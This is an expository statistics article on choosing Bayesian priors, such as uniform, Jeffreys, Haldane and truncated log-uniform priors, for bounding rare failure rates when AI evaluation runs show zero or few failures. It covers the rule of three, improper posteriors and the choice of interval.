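# Choosing priors for rare failure rates in AI evaluations

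## What test results can say about a rare failure rate

The failure rate of an AI system is the probability that it fails on one trial. A trial is a single scored test under stated conditions, and the testers decide what counts as a failure, such as a harmful answer or an agent deleting files that its user wanted to keep. Developers estimate failure rates before release by running many trials and counting the failures. The count largely determines the estimate when failures are common, but when they are rare the count is often zero, and conclusions about the true rate then depend heavily on what one believed before testing. Bayesian statistics expresses that belief as a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before the test data come in.

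A system that completes 1,000 trials without a failure (a clean run) has an observed failure rate of zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses older cases of the same kind, including a surgeon with a still-perfect record and an airline that has never had a fatality. Zero is also the true rate that would make a clean run most probable, but a clean run doesn't show that the system cannot fail. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 trials would produce the same record about nine times out of ten. The textbook margin of error doesn't capture this uncertainty, because its formula uses the observed rate and gives a margin of zero when that rate is zero. A tester therefore needs another method to draw conclusions about the true rate.

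### Trials, failures and the independence assumption

"1,000 trials" means little until the tester states what counts as one trial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes an example from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. The testers gave the model 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each, 1,640 in all. They reported that four of the prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. This gives a rate per prompt, but users receive responses, and readers can't calculate the rate per response because the card does not give the number of bad responses. When an expert attacks a model with a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial.

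The definition of failure matters as much. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses 90 prompts and 9,000 generations per model, and computes the failure rate under three nested definitions: harmful outputs only, harmful outputs plus other non-refusals, and both of these plus gibberish. The same outputs can give a higher rate under a broader definition, but never a lower one, so a run with no failures under the strictest definition may have some under the broadest.

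An agent that rarely succeeds in a single attempt may also still succeed over a long series of attempts. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, model tests in which an agent starts from a prepared state at each milestone of a dangerous task. Suppose it makes ten attempts at each of four milestones and never succeeds. These results support, at 97.5% confidence, the claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task in 169 attempts, if every failed attempt sends it back to the start. If it keeps its progress instead, they support that claim for only 10 attempts.

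Once the unit and the failure are defined, the standard calculation assumes that the trials are independent draws from the conditions of deployment, all with the same failure rate p. Independence means that someone who already knew p could not use the outcome of one trial to better predict the next. A simulation can satisfy the assumption by design. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), for instance, the target is a fixed collection of 4,961 recorded sessions, and each simulated test draws 3,000 of them at random, with replacement.

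Real test suites offer no such assurance. In Kaur's extreme case, all the failures sit in a region that users reach constantly but the tests almost never reach, so a run with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues likewise need a "transport assumption" to apply results from prepared test states to deployment, and they state that the test does not check this assumption. The calculations from here on assume independence and deployment conditions, though choosing a prior is hard even then.

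### The chance of a clean run

Under these assumptions the number of failures follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k failures in n trials is

P(k failures) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. If one holds n and k at the values the test produced and lets p vary, the same formula becomes the likelihood, a measure of how well each candidate rate accounts for the result.

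For a clean run k is 0 and the formula shrinks to its last factor. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, two in a row pass with probability (1 − p)², and so on up to

P(clean run) = (1 − p)^n.

A system with a true failure rate of 1% has a 0.004% chance of producing no failures in 1,000 trials. At a true rate of 0.1% the chance is 36.8%, and at 0.01% it is 90.5%. Kaur calculates this chance for a range of test sizes, including those of several public benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely cited set of adversarial prompts, has 520, and the largest suite in Kaur's review has 2,100.

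| True failure rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 5,000 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 60.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A system that fails on average once in 1,000 prompts has a 59.4% chance of showing no failures in a 520-prompt test and a 12.2% chance in a 2,100-prompt test. Getting that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts. For a system that fails on average once in 100 prompts, 299 are enough.

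Kaur calls these figures false-certification probabilities, a name that is easy to misread. The 59.4% is the chance of a clean run if the true rate is 0.1%. The chance that the true rate is 0.1% given a clean run is a different quantity, because it also depends on how plausible that rate was before the test.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) illustrates the formula unintentionally. The experiment made a software tool fail at preset rates and measured how much language models wrote about each failure. Mao expected the explanations to get longer as failures became rarer, then collapse past some threshold. At the three lowest rates (0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01%), none of the 90 runs of 50 trials contained a failure, and in the pooled data this looked just like the predicted collapse. But the probability of no failures in a run, (1 − p)^50, is 95.1%, 97.5% and 99.5%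 at these rates, so about 88 of the 90 runs should have had no failures regardless of what the models did. The match between the expected 88 and the observed 90 is less impressive than it looks, because Mao used one random seed for all the runs at a given rate, so the 90 runs may be closer to three independent draws.

### The rule of three

The formula also works in the other direction. Instead of starting from a failure rate, one can ask which rate would make a clean run a 5% event:

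(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 1,000 this gives 0.299%. Any higher rate would make the clean run even less likely, so the tester can report 0.299% as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n, or 0.3% here.

Most writers credit this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who set it out for doctors in 1983. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes it as a regulatory requirement for side effects not yet seen in any trial. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied it to series of keyhole operations in which surgeons had reported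 no major blood vessel injuries. Depending on the size of the series, the upper bound on the injury rate ran from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature, even irresponsible, to recommend a technique based on one such series.

The approximation always overestimates the bound, but only slightly when n is large. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne and Eddings, 2002) contains two letters on the paper by Winkler and colleagues. In one, Browne puts the excess at 7.8% for 20 trials. For 1,000 trials, it is about 0.3%. Browne also misstates the exact formula, writing 0.95 instead of 0.05, which would shrink the bound for 1,000 trials from 0.299% to 0.005%. The reply to the letter corrects the error. Eddings interprets the bound without a prior, as the failure rate at which the likelihood has dropped to one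 twentieth of its peak.

The range from 0 to 0.299% is a 95% confidence interval, where the 95% describes the procedure that produced it. As *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains for language-model tests, if the sampling were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals from such a procedure would contain the true value. The share that actually contain it is the procedure's coverage, which for some procedures is lower than the stated share.

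Suppose the true rate is 0.4% and many testers each run 1,000 trials. About 1.8% of them will see no failures and report a bound of 0.299%, which is too low. The others will see at least one failure, and the exact method will give them a bound above 0.4%. Coverage at this rate is therefore 98.2%, which is more than the guaranteed 95%.

None of this means there is a 95% probability that this particular system's failure rate is below 0.299%. People often read confidence intervals that way, and the usual wording of the rule of three ("we can be 95% confident") does little to prevent this.

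### Where the prior comes in

Assigning a probability to the failure rate itself requires a prior. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior weight of each candidate rate by its likelihood and rescales the products to sum to 1. The result is the posterior, the distribution of belief after the test.

A simple example shows how much the conclusion can depend on the prior. Suppose that only two failure rates are possible, 0.05% and 0.5%. A run of 1,000 trials with no failures has a probability of 60.6% under the lower rate and 0.67% under the higher, so the result favours the lower rate by a factor of about 91. Two testers apply Bayes' theorem correctly to this result. The first, who initially thought the two rates equally likely, now gives the higher rate a probability of 1.1%. The second, who had seen many similar systems fail and started at 99% for the higher rate, comes down only to 52%.

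In practice, the candidate failure rates form a continuous range, and the posterior is a curve over that range. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the area under that curve. Given the prior and the model, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate lies in this interval.

A proper prior has a total probability of 1. One example is the uniform prior, which gives equal weight to all failure rates from 0 to 1. An improper prior has weights whose total is infinite. Analysts sometimes use one because it looks neutral. The posterior is often still proper once the test data are included, but it may not be if the test found no failures.

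The two testers would have disagreed much less if the system had failed often. With 100 failures in 1,000 trials, the likelihood has a narrow peak around 10%, and rates of 5% or 15% are practically ruled out. Any prior that changes slowly across the peak leads to about the same posterior.

When a test of n trials finds no failures, the likelihood is highest at a failure rate of zero and falls as the rate rises, but it is almost flat at rates far below 1/n. A clean run of 1,000 trials has a probability of 90.5% if the system fails once in 10,000 trials, 99.0% if it fails once in 100,000 and 99.9% if it fails once in a million. The test barely distinguishes between these rates, so their relative weights in the posterior are almost the same as in the prior. Yet over a million uses, the first rate would produce about 100 failures and the last about one. Kaur finds the same weakness at higher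 rates. If rates of 0.1% and 0.05% start out equally likely, 520 clean prompts shift the odds between them only to 0.77 to 1.

One can also think of the prior as imaginary data. Winkler and colleagues use beta distributions as priors. A beta prior acts like an earlier sample with a given number of events and trials, so updating it means adding the real counts to the imaginary ones. Adding half an imaginary failure to 100 real ones changes almost nothing, but if there were no real failures, that half is the entire failure count.

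Winkler and colleagues take their main example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It concerns a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 0.15% of patients, and the new one has caused none in 167 patients. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old agent. Symmetric priors that statisticians usually call noninformative give 95% points from almost zero to 1.8%, so choosing one of them still brings in the analyst's opinion. Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior with its mean at the old agent's risk, and they arrive at 0.11%.

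That is about sixteen times lower than the figure the rule of three gives, and most people would find it more sensible. But it assumes that the new agent resembles the old one, and 167 patients are too few to confirm that. An agent with a true risk of 1% would have produced the same clean record about 19% of the time.

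## How the uniform, Jeffreys and similar default priors change the interval

The contrast-agent example worked because the new agent had a predecessor with a known risk. A team testing a new AI system may have no such predecessor, or may not want to defend its own opinion to a regulator. It then usually uses a default prior, a standard distribution that statisticians choose when they want the prior to have little influence on the result. The common choices for a failure rate are the uniform prior, Beta(1,1); the Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2,1/2); and the Haldane prior, Beta(0,0). After 1,000 trials with no failures, the uniform prior gives an upper bound of 0.30% and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.19%. The Haldane prior gives no bound because its posterior is not a proper probability distribution.

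### The update

A beta prior with parameters a and b gives each failure rate p a weight proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1).

The likelihood of k failures in n trials is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Bayes' theorem multiplies the two, so the exponents add up:

p^(a + k − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + n − k − 1).

After k failures in n trials, a Beta(a, b) prior gives a Beta(a + k, b + n − k) posterior, whose mean is (a + k)/(a + b + n).

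A Beta(a, b) prior can be read as imaginary data with a failures and b passes. The uniform prior is then equivalent to one failure in two trials, and the Jeffreys prior to half a failure in one trial. This is convenient for arithmetic, but it doesn't establish which prior contains no information, because counting this way means treating the Haldane prior as the one with none. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, starts the count at Beta(1/3,1/3) instead, and notes that someone who prefers the uniform prior could start it there.

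For a clean run of 1,000 trials the posterior weight is

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + 999).

Changing b has little effect here because b is added to a large number of trials without failures. Raising it from 1 to 2, with a at 1, lowers the upper bound from 0.2988% to 0.2985%. Raising a from 1 to 2 instead increases the bound to 0.47%, because a is added to a failure count of zero. Kerman points out that as a shrinks towards zero, so does every percentile of the posterior.

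### Bounds after zero, one and five failures

The table gives the 95% upper bound for 1,000 trials under five symmetric priors. Beta(1/3,1/3) is Kerman's proposed default, and Beta(0.01,0.01) is a proper prior close to Haldane's.

| Prior | 0 failures | 1 failure | 5 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1,1) | 0.30% | 0.47% | 1.05% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2,1/2) | 0.19% | 0.39% | 0.98% |
| Beta(1/3,1/3) | 0.15% | 0.36% | 0.96% |
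| Beta(0.01,0.01) | 0.0003% | 0.30% | 0.92% |
| Haldane, Beta(0,0) | none | 0.30% | 0.91% |

The uniform bound is 56% higher than the Jeffreys bound after a run with no failures, 21% higher after one failure and 7% higher after five. With dozens of events, the difference no longer matters. *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) uses the Jeffreys prior to repeat its analysis of a series that ends at 44 events in 100. The results are so similar to those under the uniform prior that they appear only in an appendix.

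More clean trials do not bring the ratio between the bounds from different priors closer to 1. After n clean trials, when n is large, the bound is a constant divided by n: 3.00/n for the uniform prior, 1.92/n for Jeffreys and 1.47/n for Beta(1/3,1/3). A million clean trials therefore give bounds of 0.00030% with the uniform prior and 0.00019% with Jeffreys, which are still in the same ratio. The bounds converge as the number of failures grows, and a very safe system may never produce enough failures for this to happen.

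The choice of prior also affects how much testing a claim requires. To show a failure rate below 0.3%, a developer needs about 1,000 trials without a failure under the uniform prior and about 640 under the Jeffreys prior. A developer who picks the prior after seeing the results could therefore make the claim from a test that is too short under the uniform prior.

Kerman's argument for the Beta(1/3,1/3) prior starts with tests that found at least one event. After a single event in a large sample, the uniform prior puts 74% of the posterior above the observed rate, so it tends to overstate rare rates. The Jeffreys prior puts 57% there and the Haldane prior 37%. Beta(1/3,1/3) comes very close to an even split, for any sample size and any number of events. But this criterion can't be applied to a test with no events, because the observed rate is zero and the whole posterior lies above it. In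 that case, Kerman asks only for a fairly high probability that the rate is below 1/n, where n is the sample size. That probability is 63% under the uniform prior, 84% under Jeffreys and 90% under Beta(1/3,1/3), and the data can't be used to decide which of these is high enough.

### The dispute over the case of zero events

Winkler and colleagues concluded that no symmetric default prior is suitable when no failures are observed. Their range of 95% points for the 167 contrast-agent patients comes from Beta(a,a) priors with a between 0 and 1. The uniform prior gives the highest value, 1.8%, and the value falls towards zero as a approaches zero. The Jeffreys prior gives 1.1%, a = 0.1 gives 0.35% and a = 0.01 gives 0.002%. The range is wider in smaller samples, extending from almost zero to 13.3% for 20 patients and to 23.8% for 10.

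This happens because these priors are U-shaped when a is below 1, with one peak at a failure rate of zero and another at 100%. A run with no failures removes the upper peak but leaves the lower one. For very small a, the result is absurd. Under Beta(0.01,0.01), a tester who has seen 1,000 trials without a failure must believe, with probability above one half, that the system fails less than once in 10^33 trials.

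Winkler and colleagues also object that any symmetric prior puts half its probability on rates above 50%, which nobody believes about a contrast agent. One can check such a prior by calculating the probability it gave the result before the test began. The probability of no failures in 1,000 trials was 1 in 1,001 under the uniform prior and 1.8% under the Jeffreys prior. A developer who sends a nearly finished system to a release test presumably thinks that result is more likely than either prior implies.

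The uniform prior still has defenders. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008) addressed the case of zero events in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* ("Bayes-Laplace" is another name for the uniform prior). According to Kerman, they criticised priors with a or b below 1, especially those close to zero, and gave examples in which such priors dominate the data even when the real sample is larger than the imaginary sample the prior represents. The figures for a = 0.01 support this criticism. The Jeffreys prior is a much milder case, since it lowers the bound by about a third.

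Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) showed in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that, of the common default priors, only the uniform prior and one by Arnold Zellner reproduce the rule of three. The uniform prior's bound solves (1 − p)^(n + 1) = 0.05, which is the exact frequentist equation with one extra trial, so for 1,000 trials both bounds round to 0.299%.

A tester who uses the uniform prior can thus report one number that satisfies both Bayesian and frequentist readers, which is useful in a safety report. But the agreement is weak evidence that the prior describes a sensible state of belief, because the frequentist procedure has to work whatever the true rate is and so takes no account of which rates were plausible. Kerman calls the rule of three a convention. He also doubts that the uniform prior deserves its reputation for caution, because its bound is the highest only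 among Beta(a,a) priors with a up to 1, and any larger a would give a higher bound.

Geisser (1984), in *On Prior Distributions for Binary Trials*, defended the uniform prior by starting from observable results. Someone who is about to run N trials and wants to be impartial about the outcome would naturally treat every possible number of failures, from 0 to N, as equally likely. The uniform prior on the failure rate implies exactly this for every N, and Geisser argued that this makes it more compelling than priors derived for the unobservable rate itself. His argument depends on accepting this kind of impartiality, which means considering 1,000 failures in 1,000 trials as likely as none, so Winkler and colleagues' objection applies here too.

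### Uniform on which scale?

The uniform prior assigns a probability of 0.1% to failure rates between 0 and 0.1%, and the same probability to rates between 50% and 50.1%. But testers can measure the same risk on other scales, and a prior that is flat on one scale is usually curved on another. According to *Reference prior for the binomial likelihood*, Thomas Bayes seems to have had doubts about choosing the uniform prior, which were part of the reason his paper did not appear in his lifetime.

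Suppose an agent works in episodes of 20 steps, and one bad step spoils the episode. If the steps fail independently with probability s, the episode fails with probability 1 − (1 − s)^20. A uniform prior on s gives a 97% probability that more than half of all episodes will fail, compared with 50% under a uniform prior on the episode failure rate. Yet after 1,000 clean episodes, both priors give an upper bound of 0.299% per episode. This is because the episode rate is close to 20 times the step rate when both are low, so a prior that is flat in one is nearly flat in the other. Near zero, both priors behave like a beta prior with a = 1.

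Other changes of scale do alter a. Suppose a harmful output reaches the user only if two independent safeguards both fail, each with probability s, so the whole system's failure rate is s². A uniform prior on s is equivalent to a Beta(1/2,1) prior on s², and the bound after 1,000 clean trials is 0.19%, the same as under the Jeffreys prior. With three such safeguards it is 0.15%. Testers can therefore all use a uniform prior and get different bounds, depending on which probability they apply it to.

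Statisticians often model probabilities through the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value from minus to plus infinity. On that scale, the Haldane prior is flat and the uniform prior peaks at a failure rate of 50%. Kerman calculates that the uniform prior puts only 1.3% of its probability on failure rates below 0.67% or above 99.33% (log-odds outside −5 to 5), compared with 21.3% for Beta(1/3,1/3).

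Under a uniform prior, the bound on the total failure rate can depend on how many types of failure a team lists. For example, a team might sort failures into privacy leaks, harmful instructions and destructive actions, and use a uniform prior over the probabilities of these three outcomes and a pass. Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, recommends this kind of uniform prior over a rival when some categories have no counts. But it implies a Beta(3,1) prior on the total failure rate, with a mean of 75%. After 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the total is 0.63%, more than twice what a uniform prior would give if the team counted all failures together. In a 2016 abstract for CARMA's *Statistics Seminar* at the University of Newcastle in Australia, Tuyl said that data with relatively many zero counts need a different method. A clean run seems to be such a case, since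 every failure category is empty.

### The case for the Jeffreys prior

In 1946, Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that avoids part of this problem. The rule makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data can separate one parameter value from its neighbours (Kass and Wasserman, 1996, *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*). For a single pass-or-fail trial, the Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)). Its square root is p^(−1/2) × (1 − p)^(−1/2), so the Jeffreys prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2).

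Jeffreys' rule is attractive because it gives consistent answers across scales. If one tester applies it to the failure rate and another to the log-odds, they will have the same prior and the same posterior after conversion. Two testers who each choose a uniform prior on their own scale may get different posteriors. The Jeffreys prior also puts more weight than the uniform prior on the low failure rates that a developer hopes for. It gives rates below 1 in 1,000 a probability of 2.0%, compared with 0.1% under the uniform prior. Both figures look low for a system that is almost ready for release.

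Jeffreys' rule depends on the design of the test. If the team had planned to continue until the first failure, instead of stopping after 1,000 trials, the Fisher information would be proportional to 1/(p²(1 − p)) and the rule would give Beta(0,1/2). If the first failure then came on trial 1,000, the upper bound would be 0.30%. A team that had planned 1,000 trials and saw the same record would report 0.39%. Many Bayesians find this hard to accept, because the likelihood of the record is the same function of the failure rate in both cases.

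Jeffreys did not regard his priors as the only correct description of ignorance, at least in his later work. Kass and Wasserman quote him comparing the choice of prior to the choice of units of measurement, which scientists could settle by international agreement. He used a flat prior when testing hypotheses about a probability. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) describes another of his proposals, for a finite population whose members either have some property or don't. He thought the uniform prior gave too little weight to the extremes, so he suggested reserving some prior probability for the cases where none or all of the members have the property. The equivalent for an AI system would be to put some prior probability on a failure rate of exactly zero, which no beta prior does.

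Kass and Wasserman warn against trusting any default prior when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters. For this purpose, even 1,000 trials of a single rate are a small sample if they produce no failures. The field has not settled on a convention since. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, compared several uniform and reference priors for counts of zero in physics and health physics, and favoured a maximum-entropy prior.

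For a clean run, there is no decisive argument for either the uniform or the Jeffreys prior, and their upper bounds differ by a factor of about 1.6. A tester who has to use a default can reasonably choose the uniform prior, because it gives the higher bound and agrees with the rule of three, and report the Jeffreys bound beside it. Values of a close to zero are much harder to defend, because they produce very low bounds that come almost entirely from the prior rather than the test.

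### One-sided and two-sided intervals

The bounds so far are one-sided: 95% of the posterior lies below them. Many programs return a two-sided interval instead, usually an equal-tailed one, which cuts off 2.5% of the posterior at each end. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, derive it for a clean run under the uniform prior. It runs from

1 − 0.975^(1/(n + 1)) to 1 − 0.025^(1/(n + 1)),

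which for 1,000 trials is 0.0025% to 0.37%.

The lower end misleadingly suggests that the test showed the system fails at least once in about 40,000 trials, although the system never failed. A rate below 0.0025% would produce no failures more than 97.5% of the time, so it explains the result better than any rate inside the interval. A rate of 0.37% would produce no failures only about 2.5% of the time, yet the interval extends that far. The interval excludes the lowest rates only because the method always cuts off part of the lower tail. With the same data, the Jeffreys prior gives a lower end of 0.00005%, about fifty times lower. Kerman adds that if the true rate is below roughly 0.025/n, the equal-tailed interval under the uniform prior will never contain it, whatever the test finds.

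Sosa and colleagues also derive the highest-density interval, the shortest range that holds 95% of the posterior. After a clean run under the uniform prior, the density is highest at zero and falls from there, so the interval runs from zero to the one-sided bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), or 0.299%. Tuyl recommended the highest-density interval with a uniform prior in a 2013 talk in the same Newcastle series.

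The highest-density interval has its own weakness, because density depends on the scale. When the same posterior is plotted against the log-odds, its peak moves from zero to a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, and the interval again has a lower end above zero. The one-sided bound is the safest choice for reporting a run with no failures, because 95% of the probability lies below a failure rate of 0.299% on any scale.

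Once the system has failed, a lower limit makes sense, since the rate can no longer be zero. With one failure in 1,000 trials, the equal-tailed interval under the Jeffreys prior is 0.011% to 0.47%. Comparisons between results should use the same kind of interval and the same prior. Cook, in *First time seeing a rare event*, considers someone who has looked at thousands of dogs and then sees one with two tails. He gives an interval of 0 to 3/N before the first sighting and 0.1/N to 4.7/N after it, and concludes that the sighting made the interval about 50% wider. The first interval is the rule of three, which is one-sided and matches the uniform prior, while the second is two-sided and uses the Jeffreys prior. With a one-sided Jeffreys bound in both cases, the upper limit roughly doubles, from 1.9/N to 3.9/N.

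## Improper priors and what happens when no failure is seen

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the Haldane prior, which is improper, gives no upper bound on the failure rate. Other improper priors give usable bounds from the same data, and one of them gives exactly the frequentist bound. Some proper priors, such as Beta(0.01,0.01), give bounds that should not be trusted, so requiring proper priors everywhere would not solve the problem. The outcome depends on where an improper prior puts its infinite weight, and on whether the tester wants to estimate the failure rate or decide if it is exactly zero.

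### Flat priors can be proper

A flat prior is improper only if its range is infinite. The uniform prior on a failure rate p has a height of 1 over a range of length 1, so its total is 1 and it is proper. The Haldane prior is improper because it is flat on the log-odds scale, which is unbounded. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) notes that the Jeffreys prior is also flat on a different scale, arcsin(2p − 1). That scale runs only from −π/2 to π/2, so the Jeffreys prior is proper.

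An improper prior is not a probability distribution, so Bayes' theorem doesn't strictly cover it. Analysts still use the formula if the prior weights times the likelihood have a finite total, which they can rescale to 1. Berger, Bernardo and Sun, in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*, regard this finite total as the minimum condition for using an improper prior. They justify using the formula by restricting the prior to a range on which its own total is finite, which makes it proper, and then widening that range towards the full range. If the condition holds, the posteriors from these proper priors converge to the one from the formula.

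With a Beta(a, b) prior on a single failure rate, the posterior after k failures in n trials is proper if a + k and b + n − k are both above zero. The Haldane prior has a = b = 0, so its posterior is proper only if there is at least one failure and at least one pass.

### The Haldane prior after a clean run

For 1,000 trials with no failures, the Haldane prior gives a posterior weight proportional to

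p^(−1) × (1 − p)^999.

At very low rates this is almost exactly 1/p. The area under 1/p between one in a million and one in 100,000 is ln 10, or about 2.3, and it is the same for every factor of ten below that. These intervals continue without end toward zero, so the total area is infinite and no 95% upper bound exists. More trials without a failure don't help, because they only raise the exponent of (1 − p).

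With the Haldane prior, a tester can't put an upper limit on the failure rate until the system has failed at least once. One failure in 1,000 trials removes the factor 1/p and gives a proper posterior, Beta(1,999), with an upper bound of 0.299%. A uniform prior gives the same posterior after 998 trials without a failure.

Kass and Wasserman describe a 1965 proposal by Novick and Hall under which a prior should behave this way. Novick and Hall wanted an "indifference prior" that is improper but becomes usable after a minimum necessary sample. For pass-or-fail trials, their rule leads to the Haldane prior, and the minimum sample is one success and one failure. On this view, a run with no failures is too little evidence for any conclusion, which is hard to accept when the run has 1,000 trials. A system with a 5% failure rate would pass all 1,000 less than once in 10^22 attempts, so the test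 clearly rules that rate out.

Approximating the Haldane prior with proper priors, by taking Beta(a,a) and letting a shrink towards zero, does not give testers a useful answer when no failure is seen. Bioche and Druilhet (2013), in *Approximation of improper priors*, show that the limit depends on whether a failure rate of exactly 0 or 1 is allowed. If these values are excluded, the limit is the Haldane prior, and a run with no failures gives an improper posterior. If they are allowed, the limit puts half the probability on a system that never fails and half on one that always fails. A single pass then rules out a system that always fails, leaving a 100% probability that the system never fails.

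### Two improper priors that give sensible bounds

Some agents run continuously, so their testers count incidents per hour instead of failures per trial. If incidents occur independently at a constant rate λ, the Poisson distribution gives a probability of e^(−λT) of seeing none in T hours. The rate can be any positive number, so a flat prior on it is improper. But after T hours without an incident, the unnormalized posterior is e^(−λT), which integrates to 1/T, so the posterior is proper. The 95% upper bound solves e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives 3.00/T. For 1,000 hours without an incident, the bound is 3 incidents per 1,000 hours, which matches the rule of three. Semkow obtains the same limit of 3.0 counts for a radiation detector that has registered nothing, and finds that a prior proportional to 1/λ fails there, as Haldane's prior does for a probability.

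Semkow's preferred maximum-entropy prior is harder to defend for a safety claim than the improper flat prior, even though it is proper. It is proportional to e^(−λT), where T is the length of the test, so it has the same effect as adding a second failure-free test of equal length, and it halves the upper bound to 1.50/T. But a system's failure rate doesn't depend on how long someone plans to test it. Semkow chose this prior because it had the lowest bias and risk of those compared. But for zero counts, that comparison uses the observed rate of zero in place of the true rate, so it favors priors that give low estimates.

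The other example comes from banking, where some groups of borrowers almost never default. British rules required banks to base their default estimates for such groups on an upper confidence bound. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2011) proved that the exact frequentist bound is also a Bayesian bound under the prior Beta(1,0), which is proportional to 1/(1 − p). This prior is improper because its total weight grows without limit as the failure rate p approaches 100%. After k failures in n trials, the posterior is Beta(k + 1, n − k), which is proper as long as at least one trial passes.

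When no failure is seen, the Bayesian and frequentist upper bounds match because they solve the same equation. Under the Beta(1,n) posterior, the probability that the failure rate is above x is (1 − x)^n, which is also the probability that a system with failure rate x produces no failures in n trials. Both methods set this probability to 5%. For 1,000 trials, both bounds are 0.2991%, compared with 0.2988% under the uniform prior. In Tasche's example, which has one default among 1,000 borrowers, both are 0.47%. He calls the improper prior conservative because it leans towards high rates, but finds the effect moderate.

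The match holds only for the upper end of the interval. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) shows that the lower end of the exact two-sided interval corresponds to a different improper prior, Beta(0,1). When no failures are seen, this prior gives an improper posterior, as Haldane's does, so the lower end has to be set to zero by hand.

These priors behave differently because a clean run is almost certain at failure rates near zero and almost impossible at high rates. The likelihood therefore cancels infinite prior weight at the high end, as in Beta(1,0) or the flat prior on λ, but not near zero. Kass and Wasserman also argue that impropriety is not the main source of trouble in practice. They take a bad posterior from an improper prior as a warning that the data contain little information about the question, and they expect a very spread-out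 proper prior to cause similar problems.

### Cutting off the prior at a floor

The obvious fix for the Haldane prior is to rule out failure rates below some floor. The usual choice is a log-uniform prior, proportional to 1/p between the floor and 1, which gives every factor of ten in that range the same probability. It appeals to testers who don't know even the order of magnitude of the failure rate. Both the prior and the posterior are proper for any floor above zero. The table shows the prior's results after 1,000 trials with no failures.

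| Lowest rate allowed | Posterior median | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,400 | 0.16% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 41,000 | 0.08% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1.3 million | 0.04% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 42 million | 0.03% |

Lowering the floor from one in a million to one in a billion roughly halves the upper bound and divides the median by about 32. The test can't help choose between these floors because it barely distinguishes between rates that low. As the floor approaches zero, so does the upper bound. When a truncated prior of this kind is applied to counts, each cut-off gives a different bound. Semkow mistakenly states that the equation for this case has no solution for any cut-off.

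Berger and colleagues note that, in general, truncating a prior doesn't solve the problem if the full prior leads to an improper posterior, because the conclusions then depend strongly on an arbitrary cut-off. Anyone who truncates therefore needs to try several cut-offs and report how much the answer changes. Kass and Wasserman add that the cut-off is a technicality when the data clearly exclude the region near it. Here a single failure is enough to exclude that region, whereas a run with no failures never can. With one failure in 1,000 trials, cut-offs of one in a million and one in a billion both give an upper bound of 0.30%.

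A floor is easier to defend if it comes from outside knowledge. A team might know, for example, that hardware faults alone cause at least one failure in 10 million trials. The prior is then informative, and the team should defend it as such.

### How software returns numbers from a posterior that does not exist

A tester who chooses the Haldane prior may never learn that the posterior is improper, because software can still return a number. In the simplest case, it applies the usual formula for the posterior mean, which gives 0/1,000, or zero, after 1,000 trials with no failures. A program that defines Beta(0,1000) as the limit of proper beta distributions will likewise report an upper bound of exactly zero. Semkow takes the same kind of limit for counts and gets a mean and variance of zero, which he rightly calls pathological.

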